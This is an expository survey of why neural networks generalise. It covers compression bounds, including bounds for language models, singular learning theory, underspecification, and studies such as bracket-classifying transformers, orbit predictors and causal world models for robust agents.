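For CIFAR-10 with δ = 0.05, a function with a 1,000-bit description can do at most 8.3 percentage points worse on new images than on the training images. With 10,000 bits, the limit is 26 points. A list of random labels takes about 3.3 bits per image, or 166,000 bits in all, and no code can shorten most such lists. At that length the limit is 107 points, which guarantees nothing because the gap can't exceed 100. So the theorem can give a useful guarantee for real labels but not for random ones, as it should.

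The code doesn't have to be used in training. Anyone can train a network, compress it and put the file size into the formula. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6%.

### Guarantees for language models

Researchers call a bound vacuous if random guessing would satisfy it. Bounds for language models used to be vacuous, partly because the tokens in a text depend on one another and the loss on a single token has no upper limit. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, dealt with both problems. They bound the average loss when the contexts come from the training text but the next token is drawn afresh. It can exceed the training loss by at most

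C ln V + √(2C) + Σ√C + (damage from compression), where C ≈ (weights / training tokens) × (bits per weight) × ln 2.

Here V is the size of the vocabulary and Σ measures how much the loss varies between tokens. In their example, the model has 50,000 possible tokens, 20 training tokens per weight and 3 bits per weight after compression. The four terms add up to about 1.8. The training loss is about 2, so the guaranteed upper limit on the loss on new data is about 3.8, while random guessing would give a loss of 11. The compressed model therefore typically gives the right token a probability of at least 2% on new data, compared with 14% on the training data and 0.002% for random guessing.

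File size is a poor measure of what a network has learned, since a huge network trained on ten examples still has a huge file. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) found much shorter descriptions by recording how to train the network instead. A student model repeatedly proposes texts for its own training, using random numbers that anyone can regenerate. A teacher model trained on real data picks one of the proposals, and the description records only which one. Recording each choice takes about three bits if the teacher accepts about one proposal in eight, and almost none if the two models agree. Anyone with the list of choices could repeat the training and get exactly the same student.

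With 20 training tokens per weight, the description takes about 1 bit per weight, and less in larger models, so the guarantee improves with size. If compression does no damage, using 1 bit per weight in Finzi and colleagues' formula lowers the total from 1.8 to about 0.7. Qiu and colleagues also found that larger models need fewer bits to reach the same loss. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its description kept growing, and the guarantee was best after about one pass. The bound therefore predicts that further passes will cause overfitting.

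But the guarantee applies to the student, which is only an approximate copy of a normally trained model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) raises the same objection to earlier bounds, which hold for compressed models and not necessarily for the originals.

These descriptions are also short only compared with the data. At 1 bit per weight, a model with a billion weights still takes up 125 megabytes, and nobody could learn anything about language by reading those bits. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) proves a bound that is closer to an explanation, because it depends on how many concepts the model needs. Choosing P concepts from a list of m adds at most P ln(em/P) to the complexity, and the bound includes a further penalty for whatever the chosen concepts miss.

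Compression bounds show that a function will generalise if it has a short description and fits the training data well. They don't explain why training finds such a function, which is the most interesting step. Finzi and colleagues concede that their own work has this gap.

### Plentiful solutions

Simple functions may be easy to find because more settings of the weights compute them. Singular learning theory, developed mainly by Watanabe, makes this precise. Let K(w) measure how far the predictions with weights w are from the truth. The relevant quantity is the share of all possible weights for which K(w) is at most some small number ε.

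Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1. If its loss is K = a² + b², the only best point is a = b = 0, and the nearly optimal weights form a small disc around it. The loss K = a²b² arises, up to a constant, in a network with one weight in each of two layers, f(x) = abx, when the right output is always 0. This loss is lowest whenever either weight is zero, so the best weights form a cross.

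| ε | Share with a² + b² ≤ ε | Share with a²b² ≤ ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

In general, the share shrinks like ε^λ, multiplied in some cases by a power of log(1/ε). The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient, and a smaller λ means near-optimal weights are more plentiful. It is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the cross. When a model has a single best point and the loss curves upwards in every direction, λ is half the number of weights. Symmetries reduce λ. For example, in the earlier ReLU network with 151 weights and 20 hidden neurons, rescaling alone lowers it from 75.5 to at most 65.5.

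The theory's main results concern Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every setting of the weights, multiplies it by the probability that those weights give to the data, and predicts with the weighted average. The free energy F is minus the logarithm of the probability that the whole model gives to the n training examples. For large n, Watanabe proved that

F ≈ nS + λ log n,

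ignoring smaller terms, where S is the average loss that the true distribution would have on the same examples. The second term comes from the volume. With n examples, the learner can rule out weights whose K is well above 1/n, so a share of about (1/n)^λ survives, and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n.

The expected error on new data, measured in the same way as K, is about λ/n. With 10,000 examples, this is 0.0001 for the disc and 0.00005 for the cross, although both models have two weights.

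If one network has two kinds of perfect solution, with λ = 1 around one and λ = 1/2 around the other, then after n examples the learner favours the second kind by a factor of roughly √n, or 100 to 1 for 10,000 examples. Bayesian learning therefore selects the solutions that generalise best according to the formula λ/n. Because λ depends on the true function as well as the architecture, the results with random labels don't rule out this theory.

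These formulas assume that the network can represent the truth exactly and that the amount of data grows while the network stays the same size. Many practical networks have more weights than training examples, so the formulas may be inaccurate for them.

### Does gradient descent choose the same solutions?

Gradient descent isn't Bayesian, and the two can give different results on the cross. With very small steps on K = a²b², gradient descent never changes a² − b². If it starts at a = 1 and b = 0.6, it ends at a = 0.8 and b = 0. A Bayesian learner has no starting point, and it puts more of its probability near the centre of the cross as its data grow.

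The two methods might still tend to choose similar functions, and Wilson cites two experiments that suggest they do. In 2021, Geiping and colleagues trained large image classifiers by computing each step from the whole dataset. These classifiers did nearly as well as networks trained the usual way, on small random batches, so the noise from the batches can't be the main reason for generalisation. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues used no gradients and instead drew weights at random until they found some that fitted the training data. Networks with these weights could generalise about as well as trained networks.

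The second experiment is good evidence for the volume explanation, because random guessing finds solutions in proportion to how common they are. But random guessing is only feasible for small problems. Getting 100 yes-or-no labels right by chance would take about 10³⁰ attempts, and a bias toward simple functions can reduce that number only by a limited amount. Neither experiment directly tests whether gradient descent tends to find solutions with a small λ.

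Researchers can estimate λ around the weights that training reaches by running gradient descent with added noise, so that it explores nearby settings, and measuring how much the loss rises. During training, this estimate jumps at certain moments, as new internal structure forms. Levine proposes studying the connection in linear networks, where theorists can calculate the whole course of training. The loss in these networks falls in steps, and the problem is to prove or refute that a suitable version of λ rises in steps at the same time. The usual definition of λ doesn't work on the plateaus between steps, because small changes to the weights there can still lower the loss.

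A related idea is that training finds flat solutions, around which small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Glowacki (2026), in *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, tested this on a particle physics task. A penalty that encouraged a physical symmetry reduced the sharpest curvature of the loss by a factor of about 13 and made the model easier to distil. But on new data from the same source, accuracy was 94.0% with the penalty and 94.2% without it. The flatter model had an advantage only when the data changed. Its performance fell less when Glowacki added noise to the particles' momenta, and it did better on other kinds of particle. So flatness alone doesn't explain generalisation. It probably can't, because rescaling a ReLU neuron can change the curvature without changing the function.

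### A bound for any trained network

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, use volume in a way that doesn't depend on how training works. They start with a probability distribution over functions that doesn't depend on the training examples. If π is the probability of the functions within a distance ε of the trained function, its gap between test and training loss is at most proportional to

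ε + √(log(1/π) / n),

plus a small term for the chance of failure. This resembles the compression bound, with log(1/π) in place of the length of the description. Each trained function gets its own bound, which is why they call it pointwise.

For fully connected networks, under simplifying conditions, this becomes

gap ≲ √((1/n) Σ (d_l + d_{l−1}) r_l),

where the sum runs over the layers, d_l is the width of layer l, and r_l is roughly the number of directions that the layer's inputs occupy. A layer can be thousands of units wide and still have a small r_l. In one network with 4,096 units in most of its hidden layers, several layers received inputs that used fewer than 25 directions.

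Li and Xu calculated the sum for image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 8.8 million for a 20-layer network to 2.6 million for a 110-layer one, while the measured gap fell from 7.5 to 5.8 points. Older measures of complexity rise with network size, so the sum is an improvement on them. On MNIST, the sum fell by a quarter as the networks got wider, but the measured gap showed no clear trend.

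The bound is also still vacuous, because the gap can't exceed 1 and the best CIFAR-10 figure, with 50,000 examples, gives √(2.6 million / 50,000), or about 7. Calculating the bound from the training data alone requires a condition that nobody has proved for real networks.

### Does simple mean legible?

A small λ means that many settings of the weights work nearly as well, but a person may still be unable to understand any of them. Levine's open problem is about whether solutions with a small λ are also understandable in the case of modular addition, for networks with squared activations, an odd modulus p and at least 2p − 1 hidden neurons. Some of these networks' perfect solutions use a single frequency in each neuron, like Gromov's. The problem is to prove or disprove that, in a bounded region containing such a solution, every perfect solution with the smallest λ has this form, apart from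 neurons that contribute nothing.

Gradient descent finds solutions of this kind, both in the earlier experiments and, for addition mod 15, in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026). But this doesn't show that λ is the reason, since the margin theorem by Morwani and colleagues gives another possible explanation. A proof of Levine's conjecture would give theorists a case in which volume alone leads to a mechanism that people can interpret. A counterexample would show that a solution can be simple in this sense without being interpretable.

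### Is there any mystery left?

Wilson thinks that theorists have exaggerated the puzzle. Compression bounds are decades old, and much simpler models also fit noise perfectly and still generalise on real data. One of Wilson's examples is a polynomial with 150 powers of x and a penalty that gets stronger for higher powers. Suppose the data are the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Every curve

x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)

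passes through all three, whatever the value of c. If the penalty on each squared coefficient grows tenfold with each power, the best choice is c ≈ −0.01, which is almost a straight line. The same polynomial can fit random points too, by using its higher powers.

Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning that the model can represent almost any function but tends to learn a simple one if it fits the data. Wilson also uses it to explain double descent, in which the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows. The error peaks when the model has barely enough parameters to fit the training data. Beyond that point, the model can fit the data perfectly in many ways, and the simpler fits become more plentiful.

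This is a convincing answer to the claim that neural networks contradict all earlier theory. But Wilson added the polynomial's penalty by hand, and nobody builds a comparable list of preferences into a neural network. Something about the architecture and training must produce a preference that suits photographs and language. Wilson acknowledges that it's an open question why larger networks seem to prefer compressible solutions more strongly.

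### Searching for programs

According to the program synthesis hypothesis, which is popular among interpretability researchers, training favors short programs. The idealized version of this is Solomonoff induction, a method from the 1960s that considers every program that could have produced the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. On a data sequence of any length, the method's total loss exceeds that of any L-bit program by at most about L ln 2. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, but proponents think that training does something similar with a manageable amount of computation.

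Their best evidence comes from inside networks. A network that groks modular addition ends up using a trigonometric algorithm instead of memorised answers. In InceptionV1, neurons that detect windows, wheels and car bodies feed into a neuron that detects cars. Many detectors also share the same early parts, much as programs reuse subroutines.

Other evidence is indirect. To approximate every smooth function of d inputs to within ε, a network needs on the order of ε^(−d/r) weights, where r measures smoothness. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 0.1 and r = 2, that is about 10¹⁵³⁶ weights. Image classifiers use far fewer, so the functions they learn must have special structure. A calculation with a moderate number of simple steps would qualify, because a network of moderate size can carry it out. Proponents also point out that separately trained networks often end up similar, as some denoisers do,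 and that real labels, unlike random ones, have a short explanation.

The indirect evidence doesn't favour programs in particular. Any preference for simple functions would explain the random-label results, and the functions could have some other structure that makes them easy to approximate. The direct evidence is more specific, but the clean examples are mostly small networks or small parts of large ones. Proponents acknowledge this but say that other networks may contain programs in a form we can't read with current tools.

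Proponents also concede two deeper problems. The first is that programs are discrete but weights vary continuously, so a smooth path from weights that carry out program A to weights that carry out program B may have no natural point at which one program becomes the other. Nobody has yet defined a space of programs inside weight space that would settle such cases. The second is that nobody can explain how gradient descent, which only follows the local slope, would find short programs among so many long ones. Some proponents hope that singular learning theory will help with both, because regions of weight space with many equivalent settings behave like smaller networks.

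Critics have called the hypothesis trivial, since any fitted curve can count as a program. Proponents answer that polynomial regression searches a narrow class of functions that a person chose in advance, while a deep network can learn almost any efficient calculation and still generalises. Another objection is that the hypothesis makes networks sound tidier than they are. Evolution also reuses parts, but it produces organisms full of fragile connections between those parts. On this view, training finds programs that are fairly simple, though not the simplest, and similarly tangled.

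## Can a theory predict what a network will do on unfamiliar inputs?

Compression bounds and the learning coefficient concern new inputs from the same source as the training data. They guarantee nothing once the source changes, for example when a hospital runs a classifier on images from a new scanner. Anyone with the weights can run the network on an unfamiliar input they already have, but it is hard to predict its behaviour on inputs that nobody has collected yet.

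Levine argues that training selects one of several algorithms that fit the data equally well. A test on held-out data from the same source can't reveal which one, because they all give the same answers on that data.

### Two ways to weigh coffee

Suppose a network estimates the weight of a bag of coffee from two numbers: x₁, the reading on a scale in kilograms, and x₂, the number of scoops in the bag. In the training data a kilogram is always three scoops, so x₂ = 3x₁. The network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which is right for every such bag if w₁ + 3w₂ = 1. It could use only the scale, with weights (1, 0), or only the scoops, with weights (0, 1/3). Then the shop buys a bigger scoop, and a 2-kilogram bag holds only 3 scoops. The scale-only network estimates 2 kilograms, while the scoop-only network estimates 1.

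This network is simple enough for us to calculate which rule gradient descent selects. Every training bag moves the weights along the direction (1, 3), so training never changes the part of the weights perpendicular to it. Starting from (0, 0), the weights end at (0.1, 0.3), and the estimate for the new bag is 1.1 kilograms. Starting from (0.9, −0.3), they end at (1, 0), and the estimate is 2 kilograms. Both starting networks output 0 for every ordinary bag, and if they train on the same data, their outputs for ordinary bags stay identical at every step.

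### Networks that differ by chance

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a general problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data but behave differently on other inputs.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test data, accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation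 Dissimilarity* (2023), the models that did better on such pairs used syntax, while the others relied on something close to a list of the words. The two groups also lie in separate low-loss regions of weight space.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. They deliberately chose training data that fit two rules. Each string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested them properly, or met neither condition, so a network could count the brackets or check the nesting. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. They were then tested on unfamiliar strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, like ")(". Some networks accepted nearly all of these strings, while others rejected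 most.

Depth, random seed and weight decay all influenced which rule a network learned. Weight decay made checking more common in networks with two layers, but counting more common in networks with one or three. A general preference for simple rules can't explain this unless the simpler rule depends on the architecture.

On the unfamiliar strings, some one-layer networks went by the first bracket alone, which neither rule predicts. They couldn't have been using this first-bracket rule on familiar strings, where it gets half of the negative examples wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that the finished network suppresses it only on familiar inputs.

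The researchers could often predict a network's rule by studying it on familiar strings. In some networks, certain attention heads (the parts that select which tokens to read) detected where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Networks with such heads usually checked the nesting. But when the researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens, networks with one type of these heads got better at rejecting wrongly ordered strings, so that type had been interfering with the nesting rule even though its presence predicted that rule. The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so an experiment on familiar inputs can reveal little about what a part does on unfamiliar ones.

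Different training runs may still have more in common than this suggests. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found small subspaces of activations that are necessary and sufficient for a task and that carry out the same computation in separately trained transformers. If this holds widely, theorists could study the shared computation and ignore what varies between runs. But a subspace can be sufficient for the training task without determining what the rest of the network does on other inputs, as the leftover bracket rule illustrates.

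### When varied data favour the general rule

For one small task, theorists can predict which rule a network will learn. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies sequences in which a trigger token appears twice, and the network must output the token that followed it the first time. In training, the same number ℓ of irrelevant tokens precedes each trigger. With ℓ = 4, the first trigger is token 5, the answer is token 6 and the second trigger is token 11. A network can find the earlier trigger and copy the next token, a mechanism called an induction head. It can also use a shortcut and copy the token at position (11 + 1)/2 = 6 without finding the earlier trigger. The shortcut fails when the number of irrelevant tokens before each trigger differs.

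The outcome depends on how much ℓ varies in the training data. If q_ℓ is the probability of a gap of length ℓ, the relevant measure is

R = (largest q_ℓ/ℓ) / (sum of q_ℓ/ℓ over all gaps).

R is 1 if every gap has the same length, about 0.14 if the lengths are spread evenly from 10 to 19, and about 0.04 if they are spread evenly from 10 to 109. Kawata and colleagues proved that when R is low enough, the network learns the induction head and handles any two gaps. When R is too high, it fails on some of them. Each gap length needs its own shortcut, so varying the lengths weakens every shortcut, but all the lengths strengthen the same induction head. Having more kinds of trigger weakens the induction head, so the highest R that works shrinks in proportion to 1/(number of triggers).

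The theorem covers a one-layer transformer after one large training step on each of its two tables of weights. It also assumes the network is given the identity of the previous token, which a real transformer would need another layer to compute. Experiments with ordinary training showed a similar transition. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports the related finding that, as the training tasks become more diverse, transformers move to a way of inferring the task that also works on unfamiliar ones.

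### Has an orbit predictor learned Newton's laws?

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested a network on planetary motion, where the underlying mechanism is known. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a 109-million-weight transformer to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. Its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. This doesn't show that it had learned Newton's mechanics, because Kepler could predict orbits from ellipses without using forces.

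Vafa and colleagues used a test called the inductive bias probe to examine how a network extrapolates from a small amount of new data. In Newton's mechanics, the state of a solar system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies, and it determines what happens next. They generated 100 small datasets in which the desired output was a linear function of the state, and fine-tuned the transformer on each. If the transformer worked from the state, then after each fine-tuning it should give similar predictions for inputs with similar states. They compared it with a model that received the true state directly. The transformer often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

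They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of gravity, and used symbolic regression to find a formula for its answers. Newton's formula is m₁m₂/r², up to a constant. For five samples of solar systems, symbolic regression found five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The comparison model's answers led to the correct formula every time.

Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead learn only what they need to predict legal moves. When they fine-tuned game-playing models to reconstruct the board, the models often produced a wrong board that still allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

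The probe changes the network's weights, so it measures how easily the network learns new tasks, not which steps it uses to predict orbits. The result is good evidence that the network couldn't transfer its knowledge of orbits to forces, but weaker evidence about how it originally predicted orbits.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the encoding was part of the problem. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions were initially no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, a weighted sum of the numbers in a bin's vector recovered its coordinate only roughly (R² = 0.86). Gravity depends on distance, which a network can't calculate without an accurate map of positions.

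Liu and colleagues used plain coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, which kept small errors from building up. With 100 past positions to work from, the network learned something like Kepler's account. Weighted sums of its activations recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² = 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two positions, the result was the reverse: 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because approximately

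next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

This is convincing evidence that a small design choice can decide between two mechanisms, but it only partly answers Vafa and colleagues. Every sun in the new data had the same mass, so a planet's position alone determined its acceleration. If the mass varied, two positions wouldn't be enough to work out the acceleration. Liu and colleagues also didn't test how their networks adapt to new tasks, though they speculate that only the Newtonian kind would cope with unfamiliar situations. The Keplerian network predicted familiar orbits more accurately over long periods, so anyone who chose between the two by test error would pick it over the Newtonian one.

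### How much does familiar behaviour reveal?

For systems that make decisions, there are exact results about what an observer can infer. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an AI knows the true effects of its decisions in the training environment and always chooses what its own model of the world predicts is best. In their example it chooses between two treatments, here A and B, for patients whose blood pressure also affects recovery. They give two models that agree on everything observable about ordinary patients but disagree about patients on a second drug, which gives everyone normal blood pressure. The recovery rates are:

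| Patients | Model of the world | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Either | 40% | 60% |
| On the second drug | First | 20% | 80% |
| On the second drug | Second | 80% | 40% |

An observer who has only seen the AI treat ordinary patients can't tell which model it has, and so can't predict its choice for the others. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition for ruling a choice out. In this example, the observer can rule out A only if

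P(normal pressure and recovery with B) + P(normal pressure and no recovery with A) > 1.

The sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Neither term can exceed the share of ordinary patients who have normal blood pressure, so the sum can exceed 1 only if more than half of them already have it. The network's behaviour on familiar inputs can therefore support a prediction here only if the change is fairly mild.

### What a robust agent must know

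We can conclude much more about an agent that does well under many different changes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, describe the environment as a causal network, in which the probabilities for each variable depend only on its direct causes. An intervention changes a variable from outside, for instance by fixing its value, without changing how the other variables depend on their causes. The agent's regret is how far its expected score falls below the best possible. They proved that if the regret is at most δ under all such interventions and random mixtures of them, the agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its score. The model is exact when δ = 0, and its error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

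The proof relies on finding the points where the best choice switches. Suppose a doctor can't tell whether an infection is bacterial or viral. Drug A cures only bacterial infections, drug B cures only viral ones, and each cure scores 1. We want to find p, the probability that a patient's infection after surgery is bacterial. We operate on patients, then leave each infection alone with probability q and make it viral otherwise. The doctor knows q. Drug A works with probability pq and drug B with probability 1 − pq, so as q rises, a doctor who chooses optimally switches from B to A when pq = 1/2. If the switch comes at q = 0.625, then p = 0.8.

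We can repeat this while preventing surgery. If the switch now comes at q = 0.833, then p is 0.6 without surgery, so surgery affects the kind of infection. This can't be just a correlation, because we decided who had surgery. Further interventions recover the rest of the causal network in the same way. If the doctor's regret can be as high as 0.05, the switch may come slightly early or late, and our estimate of 0.8 could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84.

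The observer has to know how the agent is scored. If curing a bacterial infection counted double, the switch at 0.625 would mean p = 0.53. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, an observer can't infer both an agent's goal and its model of the world from its behaviour. The theorem also requires that the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities, and that the decision doesn't change the variables that feed into the score. The second condition excludes most robots and game players, though Richens and Everitt expect they could relax it. A few finely balanced environments are exceptions to the theorem, such as those where a variable changes the spread of the scores but not their average. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a companion result for agents that pursue goals with many steps. The error in the recovered model shrinks like 1/√n when each goal is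 a chain of n smaller goals.

Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions under any known intervention. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) extends such planning to unknown shifts by having the agent track the probability that each possible shift has occurred.

The theorem doesn't show how the agent works inside. An observer could calculate the causal model from the agent's choices, but an enormous table of switch points would satisfy the theorem just as well as a network that simulates its environment. The theorem also doesn't show that any trained network is robust enough to qualify. And since the observer has to watch the agent under the interventions, the method can't replace tests on unfamiliar inputs. The theorem does show that no network could handle every such change without learning something equivalent to a causal model.

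### What a copy or a description must preserve

Like the original network, a copy can fit its training data and still go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a coffee network uses only the scale, with weights (1, 0), and someone trains a copy on its outputs for ordinary bags, starting from (0, 0). The copy ends at (0.1, 0.3). It matches the original exactly on ordinary bags, but for the bag with 2 kilograms and 3 scoops it gives 1.1 where the original gives 2. Training on more ordinary bags wouldn't fix this, but adding that one unusual bag would, because only the weights (1, 0) fit both kinds. Engineers therefore need to compare a copy with its original on inputs where plausible mechanisms give different outputs, and to find such inputs they need some idea of what the mechanisms are.

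To support predictions under distribution shift, a description must specify which properties of the input the network uses, and how its output changes when properties that normally occur together no longer do. "It estimates weight" is true of both coffee networks but doesn't help predict what either will do with a new scoop. The description must also cover parts that make no difference on familiar inputs, like the leftover bracket rule. Researchers will remove these parts if they find a circuit by deleting whatever doesn't affect familiar answers. Finally, the description must include the conditions under which each part keeps its role, because that role can change on unfamiliar inputs. Among the bracket networks' most common type of nesting-related head, a quarter reversed their behaviour on unfamiliar strings.

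To predict whether the network will be right, we also need to know what has changed in the world and what has stayed the same. A shopkeeper who knows that the network uses only the scale can buy a bigger scoop without worrying, but should test the network again after replacing the scale.
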